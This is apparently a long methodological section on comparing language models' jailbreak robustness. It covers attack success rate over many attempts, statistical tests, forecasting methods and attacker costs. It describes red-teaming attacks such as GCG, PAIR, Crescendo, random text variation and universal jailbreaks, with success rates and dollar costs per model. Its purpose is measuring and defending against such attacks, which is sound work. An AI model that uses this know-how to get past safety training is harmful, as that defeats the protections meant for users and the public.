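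A false reversal can arise when a false flag ends the search too soon. Hughes and colleagues stopped at the first flagged response and later reviewed every flagged response by hand. If the reviewer overturned the flag, the request counted as unbroken, even though the attacker had not used the rest of its 10,000 attempts. They used automatic filters to limit this, such as ignoring responses of 50 words or fewer, but some false flags got through. A model with more false flags loses more attempts, so its curve flattens too early. Hughes and colleagues attribute the flattening of Claude 3 Opus's curve at large N to this problem.

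Stopping also biases the small-N end of the curve if the tester then estimates ASR@N by drawing at random from the recorded attempts, as Hughes and colleagues describe doing. A request with p = 0.1% has a true 4.9% chance of being broken within 50 attempts. If the search succeeds on the 100th attempt and stops, a random draw of 50 of those 100 attempts contains the success half the time. Averaged over all the points at which the search might stop, the estimate is about 17%. The bias is greatest for hard requests, so it can change the order of two models with different hard tails. The figures for N = 50 and N = 100 in the study's table are therefore probably too high. The share of requests broken within the first N attempts is an unbiased estimate even when searches stop at the first success.

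Finally, a search that stops when one judge accepts a response can't be reliably rescored with a stricter judge. If the lenient judge ends the search at attempt 20 and the stricter judge later rejects that response, the search has skipped later attempts that might have satisfied the stricter judge, so the ASR under that judge is too low.

### Comparing unequal attacks

A change of procedure can look like an effect of N, as in the reversal between two attacks on Vicuna that Nguyen and colleagues report. In the original test, the fictional-scenario attack got one response per request, while rewriting got five separate searches of up to five rounds each, or up to 25 responses, and rewriting won. In the revised test, the fictional-scenario attack got five responses per request, while rewriting got one search of up to five rounds, and the fictional-scenario attack won.

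One attack was given more attempts and the other fewer, so neither test shows how the two compare when N is the same for both and increases. Rewriting also had only one starting point instead of five, which limits the kinds of prompt it can discover, apart from any effect of having fewer attempts.

The reversal disappears if the same four results are arranged by the number of independent tries, counting a whole rewriting search as one try:

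| Attack | One try | Five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional scenario | 32% | 66% |
| Rewriting | 16% | 64% |

The fictional attack is ahead in both columns, though only by one request out of 50 in the second. It is also ahead when we count responses instead of tries. At five responses, it leads by 66% to 16%. At 25, rewriting reaches 64%, but the fictional attack's expected ASR can't be lower than it was at five. The data therefore contain no reversal at matched budgets.

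Decoding temperature can cause the same confusion between models. When Hughes and colleagues repeated their text attack at temperature 0 instead of 1, the final ASR fell by 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a tester who left two models at different temperatures could easily rank them in the wrong order. Temperature affects the comparison even when both models share it. Under one attack in *Depth, Not Breadth*, ASR@100 without any defence was 97% for Gemma 2 9B and 96% for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, but 74% and 83% at temperature 0. If the one-attempt figures come from a test at temperature 0 and the many-attempt figures from a test at temperature 1, a change in ranking could be due to the temperature rather than the number of attempts.

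Some testers also adjust the attack's strength for each model. Gray Swan's defended model Cygnet had an ASR of 5% under the standard text attack of Hughes and colleagues, the lowest in the study. After the researchers wrote a system prompt specifically for Cygnet, its ASR was 67% with 6,000 attempts, higher than that of Gemini 1.5 Pro (45%) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (58%) with the same number of attempts. This shows that Cygnet can be broken, but not that it is weaker than the Gemini models, because they were tested with the standard attack.

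Biroli also tuned the attack's random noise for each model to bring their median p to a similar level, which can be hard to do precisely. For Llama 3.1 8B, raising the noise from 0.013 to 0.017 raised the median p from zero to 18%. This tuning is useful for studying the shapes of curves, but it makes them start at a similar height, and curves that start close together can cross even if their slopes differ only slightly. The result also depends on the judge. Under Granite, Qwen2.5-7B has a higher average barrier than Qwen2.5-3B (4.40 against 3.07), so its typical request is harder to break. When HarmBench scores the same responses, the order reverses (6.07 against 6.53).

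### A hundred copies of one attempt

The replicated attempts in *Depth, Not Breadth* used a fixed attack template that produced the same prompt every time, and the model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The 100 responses to each request differed only because of small numerical effects from the server's batch processing. Reading the responses would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers propose a simple check, which divides the median number of distinct responses per request by N, the number of attempts. With 100 attempts, the result is 1 if all the responses to each request are different and 0.01 if they are all the same. After the researchers raised the temperature to 1 and repeated the experiments, their main tests scored between 0.97 and 1.

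A low score is a warning and doesn't prove an error. A filter that blocks a request may return the same refusal every time, and a model that refuses consistently may use nearly the same words. In these cases the low score is a sign that the defence is working. A high score doesn't guarantee useful variety either. In another experiment, the team compared an attack that scrambled characters with one that paraphrased the request, each with a median of 100 distinct prompts per request. One filter let at least one prompt through on 93 requests for the scrambling attack and 67 for the paraphrasing attack. For another filter, the figures were 53 and 86. A new prompt gives the attacker a new chance only if it changes something the filter is sensitive to.

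A false reversal can arise when one model's responses vary more across repeated attempts than the other's. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature 0. The responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. If a tester repeated a harmful prompt 100 times at this setting, the repeats would amount to little more than one real attempt on Haiku but perhaps dozens on Sonnet. Sonnet's curve could then rise above Haiku's solely because of how the test was run.

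### One success or all successes

Monteuuis and colleagues use the "all" rule, which counts a jailbreak only if all k of the judge's verdicts are "harmful". Their ASR therefore falls as k grows, whereas ASR@N rises with N because it uses the "at least one" rule.

Mixing the two rules can produce a false reversal. Suppose one model has p = 50% on every request, and another has p = 100% on 40% of requests and zero on the rest. Under the "at least one" rule, the first model has the higher ASR at every N. Under the "all" rule with k = 10, the first model scores 0.1% and the second 40%. The scores under both rules are correct, but the "all" score doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who needs only one success.

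Much of the instability that Monteuuis and colleagues measured came from the judge. They tested 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points, and for the attack PAIR it fell from 96% to 80%. With the judge's own temperature set to 0, the decline vanished. At a judge temperature of 1, the ASR of a multi-turn attack called Crescendo with ten verdicts was 32%, compared with 86% at temperature 0. (The paper's introduction describes this effect as inflating the ASR, but the results show a fall.)

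Randomness in the judge's verdicts pushes results under the two rules in opposite directions. If a borderline response is judged harmful 20% of the time, ten verdicts include at least one harmful one 89% of the time and are almost never all harmful. A tester who wants ASR@N should therefore settle on one verdict for each response before checking whether any attempt succeeded. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 makes its verdicts repeatable, but it can still repeat the same error.

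The paper's three attacks ranked in the same order under all these settings, which is somewhat reassuring, although this is a ranking of attacks, not models. The sample was small. The main text mentions a set of ten prompts, but the confidence intervals in the appendix are calculated for 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each. Nearly all the reported rates and differences are multiples of 2%, which fits ten prompts with five seeds, or 50 runs. In that case, the true intervals are about ten times as wide as those in the appendix.

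### Could the Opus and GPT-4o-mini swap be chance?

Even with a perfect judge and identical procedures, the result depends on which requests are in the test set. With 159 requests and an ASR near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 159), or about 4 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 8 points either way.

That interval is for one model. When two models face the same requests, McNemar's exact test is a more sensitive way to compare them. It uses only the requests on which the models differ, because requests that both resist or both fail don't show which is safer. If the two are equally vulnerable, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either model, and the test calculates how often a split at least as uneven as the one observed would then occur by chance.

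After 10,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues had broken about 151 of the 159 requests on GPT-4o-mini and 147 on Claude 3 Opus. The published figures don't show which requests these were. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if GPT-4o-mini failed on all 147 requests that Opus failed on, plus four more. If the two models were equally robust, each of those four disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, so all four would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)^4 = 0.125. Even then, the final gap would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

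The real p-value is probably higher, since the total gap is usually the net result of disagreements in both directions. In a comparison of two attacks in *Depth, Not Breadth*, one broke 16 requests and the other 13. That gap of three came from 17 disagreements, split ten to seven, which gives p = 0.63. For Opus and GPT-4o-mini, the most mixed case possible is a split of 12 to 8, with p = 0.50.

A reversal also needs a real difference in the opposite direction at small N. At N = 50, Opus's ASR was 3.4 points higher, a difference of about five requests. If the models disagreed on only those five requests, p would be 0.0625. So even under the most favorable assumptions, neither difference in the supposed reversal is statistically significant.

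The regrading adds to the doubt. Opus had 12 unbroken requests at the end, and the researchers report that some attacks on Opus had stopped early because of false flags. If four of those attacks had continued and succeeded, the final gap would have been zero. The curves may really cross, but these data don't establish that they do.

The study's error bars don't help identify a false reversal, because they come from redrawing the order of attempts while keeping the same 159 requests. By N = 10,000, each redraw uses nearly all the recorded attempts, so the bars shrink to almost nothing at the point where the comparison matters.

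### Intervals for a gap, a curve and a ranking

A paired bootstrap over requests takes account of the choice of requests. It works like this:

1. Draw 159 requests at random from the 159 in the test set, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For every request drawn, take the records of both models.
3. Calculate the gap between the two models' ASR@N at each N of interest.
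4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the gaps at a given N form the interval for that N.

The bootstrap is paired because it keeps the two records together. Suppose two models have ASRs of 60% and 50%. If the tester had used a different set of 159 requests for each model, the standard error of the ten-point gap would be 5.6 points, which is too large for the gap to be conclusive. If the tester had used the same 159 requests for both and the models' results differed on 14% of them, the standard error would be 2.9 points, which is small enough to make the gap clear.

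The tester can also resample the attempts within each request, as *Depth, Not Breadth* does. When N equals the number of recorded attempts, this tends to lower the estimate, because a request with one success in 100 attempts loses that success in 37% of resamples, while a request with no successes can never gain one. This probably explains why the paper's intervals are so lopsided, such as 51% to 70% around an estimate of 67%. Recording several times as many attempts as the largest N being studied reduces the problem.

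An interval at one N is not enough for someone who searches the whole curve for a crossing, because every extra N is another chance to be misled by noise. A band for the whole curve corrects for this. Let D(N) be the measured gap and s(N) its standard error. For each bootstrap sample, with gap D*(N), find the largest value of

|D*(N) − D(N)| / s(N)

over all the N in the search. Let c be the number that this largest value stays below in 95% of samples. The band is then D(N) ± c·s(N), and it should contain the entire true curve about 95% of the time. The data support a reversal if the band is entirely above zero at one N and entirely below zero at another. It's best to leave out any N at which both models are at 0% or 100%, since s(N) is zero there.

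If the tester chose two values of N before seeing the data, two ordinary 95% intervals are enough to establish a reversal without a band, provided one interval lies entirely above zero and the other entirely below.

The same resampling gives intervals for ranks. The tester ranks all the models at a fixed N in each bootstrap sample, then reports the range that covers the middle 95% of each model's ranks. Among the six commercial models at N = 10,000, Opus and GPT-4o-mini would almost certainly have overlapping ranges. GPT-4o has 141 broken requests, only six fewer than Opus. That gap would be significant if all the disagreements between the two models went one way (p = 0.03), but a split of seven to one would give p = 0.07. A table that lists these three models as fourth, fifth and sixth safest is more precise than the data allow.

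### More requests or more attempts?

The variance of a measured ASR@N has two parts:

(B + W) / R.

R is the number of requests. B is the variance between requests in their true chance of being broken within N attempts, and W is the average variance due to luck in the attempts. More attempts per request reduce W but leave B unchanged. More requests reduce the effect of both.

Model C, the artificial model with the heavy hard tail, has an ASR of about 50% at N = 22. With 159 requests and 22 attempts on each, the standard error is 4 points. Unlimited attempts on the same requests would lower it only to 3.2 points. About 245 requests with 22 attempts each would also lower it to 3.2 points, for a total of 5,400 attempts.

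The extra requests have to be different from the old ones. Nguyen and colleagues used a 50-request subset of AdvBench because the full set contains duplicates and near-duplicates, which increase R but add little new information.

Adding attempts is sometimes the better choice. A tester needs at least N attempts to measure ASR@N without relying on a fitted curve. More attempts also help when successes are very rare. Gemma 2 9B's ASR@100 of 15% behind SAGE depended on only 22 successes in 10,000 attempts, so a few more or fewer successes by chance could shift it by several points. And if the test set contains every request that matters, such as a fixed list of prohibited tasks, B is no longer a source of error, which leaves only W.

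Opus and GPT-4o-mini are the opposite case. After 10,000 attempts, each model had about a dozen or fewer unbroken requests, and more attempts would leave even fewer to compare them on. At the same percentages, the final gap would be statistically significant at the 5% level with about 240 requests if every disagreement favoured Opus, and with about 760 if the disagreements were as mixed as possible.

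## Can a few attempts predict the order after thousands?

Making 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests produces about 1.6 million responses per model, and each response needs a verdict. Many testers can make only a hundred or so attempts per request and want to forecast the rest of the budget curve. To rank two models, a forecast only has to show which curve will be lower. An average error of two points is small enough to rank models that are 20 points apart, but not models that are one point apart.

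### Why the obvious forecast runs low

The obvious method is to estimate the chance that a request is broken within N attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the request's observed success rate. Chen and colleagues showed that this estimate is too low on average. It is especially poor for forecasting because p is zero for every request with no observed success, so the predicted chance stays at zero however large N is.

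Suppose each attempt at a request has a 0.5% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 99.3%. A tester makes 100 attempts and uses the observed success rate to forecast the result for 1,000. All 100 attempts fail 61% of the time, and the forecast is then 0%. If even one succeeds, the forecast is almost 100%. Over many such tests, the forecast averages about 39%.

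When N is ten times the number of recorded attempts, the method treats every request with at least one success as almost certain to be broken and every other request as unbreakable. For a whole test set, a forecast of ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts is therefore close to ASR@100. Feng and colleagues tested this forecast on their 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, and it was 12.04 points too low on average.

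### Extending a straight line

Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law, −log(ASR@N) = a · N^(−b), to results from up to 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the attack success rate (ASR) at 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

Forecast errors of 4.6 points would leave the order of three of the six models in doubt. At N = 10,000, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o are all within about six points of one another. If the forecasts for two of them miss by 4.6 points in opposite directions, the forecast gap is wrong by 9.2 points. The other 12 pairs of models are more than ten points apart, so errors of this size would not change their order.

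Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object to fitting such lines by ordinary regression, which assumes that the points are independent and equally noisy. The points on a budget curve are not independent, because they all come from the same recorded attempts. For a single request, the estimate at one N determines the estimates at every other N. The noise also varies with N. For a request with p = 1% and 100 recorded attempts, the paper's formulas give a standard deviation of 1 percentage point for the estimate at N = 1 and 48 percentage points at N = 100.

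Their other objection is that a power law may hold only at large N, or not at all. In their example, the unbroken share is the sum of two power laws, one that starts large and shrinks quickly and one that starts small and shrinks slowly. A tester who makes few attempts sees only the first, but the second determines the curve at large N.

In their tests, the straight line did badly and often predicted success rates above 100%. However, the line they write down differs slightly from the one Hughes and colleagues used. It makes −log(ASR@N) linear in log N, while the original makes the logarithm of −log(ASR@N) linear in log N, so the original can't predict rates above 100%. The objections about noise apply to both versions, but the test results may make the original look worse than it is.

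### Fitting the spread of difficulty

Instead of extending the curve, a tester can estimate how p is distributed over the requests and calculate ASR@N from that. A hundred attempts can't measure a p well below 1%, but they do show how many requests are that hard. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* builds a forecast on this:

1. Record the share of successful attempts for each request.
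2. Sort these shares into bins, with the requests that had no successes in the lowest one.
3. Choose the distribution that best matches the number of requests in each bin.
4. Calculate ASR@N from that distribution at any N.

On synthetic data, this method's relative error in the slope b was about a tenth of the straight line's. That figure measures error in the slope rather than in the ASR, and even a small slope error can greatly change the number of attempts at which two lines cross. If two lines cross at 32 attempts and their slopes differ by 0.2, estimating that difference as 0.1 would put the crossing at 1,024 attempts.

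Kazdan and colleagues found that the bins push too much of the fitted distribution towards zero, so the forecasts at large N are consistently too low. They dropped the bins and fitted a Beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and attempts, choosing the α and β that make the full set of observed counts most probable. A request with no successes in 100 attempts is then evidence that its p is small, but the fit doesn't force p to zero.

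They also changed where the attempts go, sending each new one to the request with the fewest successes so far or, if several are tied, to the one with the fewest attempts. Most attempts therefore go to the requests where attacks rarely succeed, which matter most when N is large. Unequal numbers of attempts don't bias the fit, because the rule for choosing the next request depends only on results already recorded. For the same reason, a tester who stops attacking each request at its first success can still use this fit, as long as the judge scored that success correctly.

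Kazdan and colleagues tested forecasts for up to N = 1,000 attempts, using recorded attempts at jailbreaks and at mathematics and programming problems. Their method generally came closest to the measured curve. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives', so its typical error was less than a third as large.

One of their simulations had 64 problems, with per-attempt success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only 256 attempts in total. The typical error in predicting the result at 1,000 attempts was about 17 points for the binned fit, 0.4 for the Beta fit with attempts split equally among the problems, and 0.2 for the Beta fit when the attempts went to the hardest problems. But this simulation was easier to predict than most real test sets, because the correct answer was about 99.9% and the data came from a distribution that a Beta can match exactly.

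### From 100 attempts to 1,000 with SABER

Feng and colleagues use the same kind of Beta fit in a method called SABER, but they take only α from it. At large N, the unbroken share is roughly a constant times N^(−α). Dividing the expression for N attempts by the one for n recorded attempts removes the constant and leaves

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α.

This is called the anchored estimator because the forecast starts from the measured ASR@n. An error in β therefore has no direct effect, and the forecast matches the data at N = n even if the Beta distribution doesn't fit perfectly.

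GPT-4.1-mini has a measured ASR@200 of 83.34% under random text variation, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge, which leaves 16.66% of requests unbroken. With its fitted α of 0.37, going from 200 to 1,000 attempts multiplies the unbroken share by (200/1,000)^0.37, or 0.551, leaving 9.2%. The forecast ASR@1,000 is therefore 90.8%, which is 1.8 points below the measured 92.62%.

In their own test, Feng and colleagues drew 100 attempts per request from 10,000 recorded ones and repeated the draw five times. For this combination, SABER's average forecast of ASR@1,000 was 89.44%, compared with 77.23% from the obvious method. Across all 12 combinations, SABER's average error was 1.66 points with 100 attempts per request, about 2.3 points with 50, and about 1.3 points with 200.

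Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. The worst forecast, for GPT-4.1-mini under text variation with a language-model judge, was 6.05 points too low. The average error of 1.66 points is small enough to separate most of the models that Hughes and colleagues tested, but an error of 6.05 points is larger than all but one of the gaps among their three most vulnerable models.

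### Does the curve stay a power law?

All these forecasts depend on what happens to the curve outside the measured range. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that a strong attack can change its form. They write the unbroken share as

1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN).

If μ is zero, the unbroken share follows a power law. If μ is above zero, the exponential factor eventually dominates, and the unbroken share falls much faster than any power law.

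μ is positive if even the hardest request has some minimum chance of success per attempt, and zero if some requests have chances arbitrarily close to zero. With a minimum of 0.1%, the exponential factor is about 0.90 after 100 attempts, so a tester who stops there would barely notice it, but it falls to about 0.37 after 1,000 attempts and 0.00005 after 10,000.

Halder and colleagues found that when they sampled responses to plain requests, the attack success rate grew slowly with the number of attempts, following a power law. When they added text produced by the attacks GCG or AutoDAN, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B departed from a power law, while the curve for a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to one. If that difference is real, two models can follow different laws under the same kind of attack, and a method that assumes one law for both could rank them wrongly.

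Biroli attributes the exponential part of the curve to the limited number of requests, because the hardest request alone eventually determines its shape. To check this, Biroli drew random subsets of different sizes from 400 requests. Each subset's curve followed the general trend until its hardest request alone determined the shape, which took more attempts in larger subsets.

Biroli also disputes the power law itself. A power law would have a constant slope, but for Qwen2.5-7B under the HarmBench judge, the slope rose from 0.13 at N = 30 to 0.37 at 300 and 0.65 at 3,000. The size of the test set should matter little in this range, because no single request accounted for more than half of the unbroken share at any N up to 5,000.

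Both accounts could be right about their own experiments. Halder and colleagues used optimised attack text, while most of Biroli's experiments added random noise to the model's input, and Biroli's model doesn't cover attacks such as GCG. Adding more requests of the same kind would help to show what causes the exponential stretch. If the stretch then starts at a larger N, the cause was the size of the test set. If it starts at the same N no matter how many requests are added, the attack has a minimum chance of success on every request.

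Judge errors are a third possible cause. If a judge wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless responses, every request has an apparent p of at least 0.3%. The measured curve then becomes exponential after a few hundred attempts, whatever the model's true values of p. In Biroli's data for Qwen2.5-3B, the curve becomes exponential at about 100 attempts under the Granite judge, whose flags on the hardest requests were almost all false.

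Biroli compared forecasts of the unbroken share up to N = 10,000, all based on the first 100 variations of each request. Across two models and three ways of judging, the barrier model was typically wrong by a factor of 1.04 to 1.23, the Beta fit by 1.25 to 1.94, and the straight line by 1.4 to 20. If 10% of requests are really unbroken, a factor of 1.23 means a forecast of about 8% or 12%, and a factor of 1.94 means about 5% or 19%. An error of 1.23 is small enough to separate models five points apart, but an error of 1.94 may not be.

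A better fit doesn't always matter for a ranking, though. On Qwen2.5-3B under Granite, the barrier model beats the Beta fit only beyond about 300 attempts, when fewer than one request in 1,000 is still unbroken. At that point, both forecasts of the ASR are very close to 100%.

The barrier model used 300 responses to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 responses per request, to predict the result of 10,000 attempts. The comparison is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but weaker evidence that a few attempts are enough to predict it.

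### Rare prompts that work well

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) covers a different case, in which a developer tests a few thousand prompts before release and users then send many millions. Even if every tested prompt has a low chance of producing a certain harmful output, a rare prompt among the millions may have a high chance of producing it.

The paper forecasts the share of prompts whose chance of success exceeds a chosen threshold when no tested prompt has reached it. It uses extreme value theory, which estimates how large the largest values in a much bigger sample are likely to be. The paper's Gumbel-tail method, which fits only the upper end of the measured values, worked better than fitting a log-normal distribution. The log-normal fit moderately underestimated the chances for the most extreme prompts, and so greatly underestimated how often such prompts occur.

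This method studies the prompts that work best, which a developer worried about millions of users needs to know about. The other methods study the opposite end of the distribution, because ASR@N on a fixed test set depends at large N on the requests that are hardest to break. The two problems overlap when an attacker varies the prompt for a single request. If one variation in 10,000 works half the time and the rest almost never do, 100 attempts will include that variation only about 1% of the time. The number of successes would almost always be zero, but the other variations' chances of success might show how close they came to working. The paper's errors concern the frequency of rare prompts, so they can't be compared with a gap in ASR between two models.

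### Forecasting the order instead of the level

Feng and colleagues, Kazdan and colleagues, and Biroli all report how far their forecasts are from the measured curve, but not how often the forecasts rank two models correctly. Feng and colleagues' published figures allow a small test of this because they include forecasts for GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B under three attacks and two judges. The table shows Llama's ASR@1,000 minus GPT-4.1-mini's, in percentage points, with both forecasts based on 100 attempts per request.

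| Attack and judge | Measured gap | SABER | Obvious method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, HarmBench classifier | +24.8 | +25.7 | +36.6 |
| ADV-LLM, language model | +27.1 | +29.8 | +39.1 |
| Text variation, HarmBench classifier | +4.9 | +7.0 | +3.9 |
| Text variation, language model | −0.6 | +6.3 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak-R1, HarmBench classifier | −1.3 | −3.3 | −10.9 |
| Jailbreak-R1, language model | −5.7 | −7.3 | −17.0 |

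SABER orders the models correctly in five of the six cases. The obvious method does so in all six, even though its errors in the predicted attack success rate are seven times as large. Under text variation, its forecasts are 15 to 23 points too low for both models, so the errors almost cancel in the difference between the two forecasts. Because the obvious forecast is close to ASR@100, its six correct orderings also suggest that the models were already in the same order at 100 attempts as at 1,000.

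SABER's mistake is in the case mentioned earlier, where the fitted Beta curves cross too soon. The real gap is only 0.6 points, about one request out of 159, but SABER forecasts a gap of 6.3 points in the other direction. That is more than three times what the variation between its five draws would explain, so repeating the forecast would keep giving the same wrong answer. The cause is probably the Beta distribution, which fitted GPT-4.1-mini's results only marginally here.

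The figures from Hughes and colleagues allow another test, which includes two models that changed places. For each of the six models, a straight line on logarithmic scales through the attack success rates (ASRs) at 50 and 250 attempts can be extended to 10,000. This gives forecasts of 94.6% for GPT-4o-mini, 93.8% for Claude 3 Opus, 84.3% for GPT-4o, 78.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 68.6% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 50.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average error is 2 percentage points, and all 15 pairs of models are in the right order. The lines for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini, the pair that changed places, cross at about 445 attempts, and their measured curves cross between 250 and 500.

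That is encouraging, but it is only one swap, and it is too small to be statistically significant. The forecast gap between the two models is 0.8 points, less than the average error. The published figures at N = 50 and N = 250 also draw on far more than 250 attempts per request, so a tester with only 250 would have noisier lines. Assuming that the order at N = 250 would last gives the right answer for 14 of the 15 pairs. A forecasting method has to beat that assumption to be useful for ranking, and showing that it does would take a test on many pairs that change places.

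### What the data allow beyond the last attempt

Some conclusions need no fitted curve at all. If attempts are independent, then for any N above n

ASR@n ≤ ASR@N ≤ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)^(N/n).

The lower limit holds because the curve never falls. The curve reaches the upper limit only if every request has the same p, because any variation in p makes the curve rise more slowly.

If one model's upper limit is below another's lower limit, the two can't have changed places. Suppose two models have ASRs of 1% and 10% after 100 attempts. The first can't reach 10% before about 1,050 attempts, so their order is safe until then. If the ASRs are 30% and 40%, the order is guaranteed only up to 143 attempts. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 1.0% and 9.2% after 15 attempts, the guarantee would end at about 144, assuming independent attempts and exact figures. (Fable's figure comes from only five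 successful attacks, so the real guarantee is shorter.)

Past that point, the order depends on requests on which every test attempt failed, and the data may contain almost no information about them. Suppose Models G and H both have p = 5% on 80% of requests. On the other 20%, G has p = 0 and H has p = 0.001%. In a test of 159 requests with 100 attempts on each, there is a 97% chance that no attempt succeeds on H's hard requests, just as none succeeds on G's. Any method would then make the same forecast for both models.

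A third model has an ASR of 85% after 100 attempts, and its ASR never rises further. G and H both look safer after 100 attempts, at just under 80%. G stays safer than the third model because its ASR can't exceed 80%, but H becomes less safe after about 29,000 attempts, when its ASR passes 85%.

A more flexible curve doesn't solve this. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share of unbreakable requests to the Beta distribution, and Kazdan and colleagues tried a version of this, but 100 failures aren't enough to distinguish an unbreakable request from one with p = 0.001%. Kazdan and colleagues note that even with unlimited attempts on every request, their method converges on the best-fitting Beta distribution, which may not give the true ASR. SABER's published confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in α, but it treats the measured ASR@n as exact and the Beta distribution as correct.

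Only more attempts on the unbroken requests can narrow the range of possible values for p, the chance that one attempt succeeds. If n attempts on a request all fail, the 95% upper limit on its p is about 3/n. Ruling out a p of 0.001% therefore takes about 300,000 failed attempts on a single request.

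## Which attacker budget should count?

An attack that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts matters only if someone can make that many. Testers can also measure an attacker's budget in money, computation or time, and the choice of unit can change which of two models looks safer.

### The same attack in dollars

Hughes and colleagues published the cost and success rate of their text attack. The cost covers the model under attack and GPT-4o, which judged the responses.

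| Attempts (N) | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $6.55 → 57.9% | $1.61 → 54.5% |
| 100 | $13.11 → 65.8% | $3.21 → 64.1% |
| 500 | $65.55 → 80.1% | $16.05 → 80.6% |
| 1,000 | $131.09 → 84.8% | $32.10 → 85.1% |
| 10,000 | $1,310.92 → 92.5% | $321.00 → 94.9% |

Opus and GPT-4o-mini change places when compared at equal attempts, but not at equal spending. An attacker who spends about $13 succeeds on 66% of requests against Opus, while one who spends $16 succeeds on 81% against GPT-4o-mini. The extra $3 doesn't explain the gap, because attacks on GPT-4o-mini already reach 75% for under $10. They match the success rate on Opus, roughly, for a quarter of the money, so GPT-4o-mini is the weaker model at every budget where the figures allow a comparison. The other 14 pairs have the same order at equal spending as at equal attempts.

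The judge accounts for much of this spending. For GPT-4o-mini, 100 attempts cost about 16 cents for the model and $3.05 for the judge, which is 95% of the total. If judging Opus cost about the same, Opus itself took about $10 of the $13. An attacker who can recognise a useful answer by reading it doesn't need to pay for the judge, and would get about 60 times as many attempts on GPT-4o-mini as on Opus for the same money, instead of four times as many.

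The dollar amounts are approximate. They rise almost exactly in proportion to N, but real spending should rise more slowly as requests break, because the attack stops on each request once it succeeds. The judge's share was also 95% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, yet 100 attempts on Flash cost $21.67, nearly seven times as much as on GPT-4o-mini. Hughes and colleagues probably spread the cost of each full run evenly over its attempts, and the run on Flash was longer because fewer requests broke. If so, the amounts for small budgets are too low, but by a similar factor for Opus and GPT-4o-mini, whose budget curves are close together.

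Prices also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If Anthropic had cut the price of Opus, each attempt would have been as likely to fail as before, but the model's advantage measured in dollars would have shrunk.

### Paying once for a jailbreak that works everywhere

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, measured the cost of finding universal jailbreaks on newer models. These jailbreaks work on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. An attacker who finds one can reuse it, whereas the random text variations of Hughes and colleagues require a new search for every request.

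In mid-2026, a team running tests for the research organisation FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on each model. Finding one universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could estimate only a minimum cost for those two.

Human skill changed these numbers more than any plausible change in price would. Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 (6.3%) were universal jailbreaks on Grok and 18 (1.8%) on Gemini. Of 500 combinations chosen by an experienced red-teamer, 385 (77%) worked on Grok and 231 (46%) on Gemini. Grok still had the higher success rate, but the ratio between the two models fell from 3.5 to 1.7. Neither the number of attempts nor the price of model access accounts for the red-teamer's years of practice.

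### Computation and the size of the model

Anyone can run an open model on their own hardware, where the main expense is computation. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), single steps of arithmetic. A model is made up of adjustable numbers called parameters, and processing one token takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass that GCG uses to work out how to change a prompt takes about four more per parameter. An attack on a model with eight billion parameters therefore takes about eight times as much computation as the same attack on a model with one billion.

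When Beyer and colleagues compare models directly, they divide the FLOPs by the number of parameters so that small models aren't at a disadvantage. In effect, the attacker can process the same number of tokens on each model. This is a fair way to compare safety training, but it doesn't show what an attacker can achieve with a fixed amount of computation.

In their results for bare requests, Llama 3.1 8B was more vulnerable than Gemma 3 1B at equal numbers of attempts, but not at roughly equal computation. One attempt on Llama takes about as much computation as eight on Gemma, which is close to the ten-to-one ratio used here. Gemma's ASR after ten attempts (19%) is higher than Llama's after one (12%), and its ASRs after 100 and 1,000 attempts (32% and 45%) are within a point of Llama's after ten and 100.

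The GCG reversal between these two models requires little extra computation. One GCG step takes about as much computation as sampling 92 responses, so 250 steps take as much as sampling 23,000. Sampling 50 responses at the end instead of one adds only about 0.2% to the total, yet it reverses the models' ranking. On a plot of ASR against computation, the results for one and 50 responses would be at almost the same point on the horizontal axis.

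The attacker's best strategy also depends on the budget's unit. New variations work better than repeats when the budget counts responses. But Biroli shows that when it counts computation, an attacker can save some by repeating a variation, because the model can reuse its work on a prompt it has already processed. If processing a prompt takes as much computation as generating a response, the optimum under Biroli's fit is about four responses per variation.

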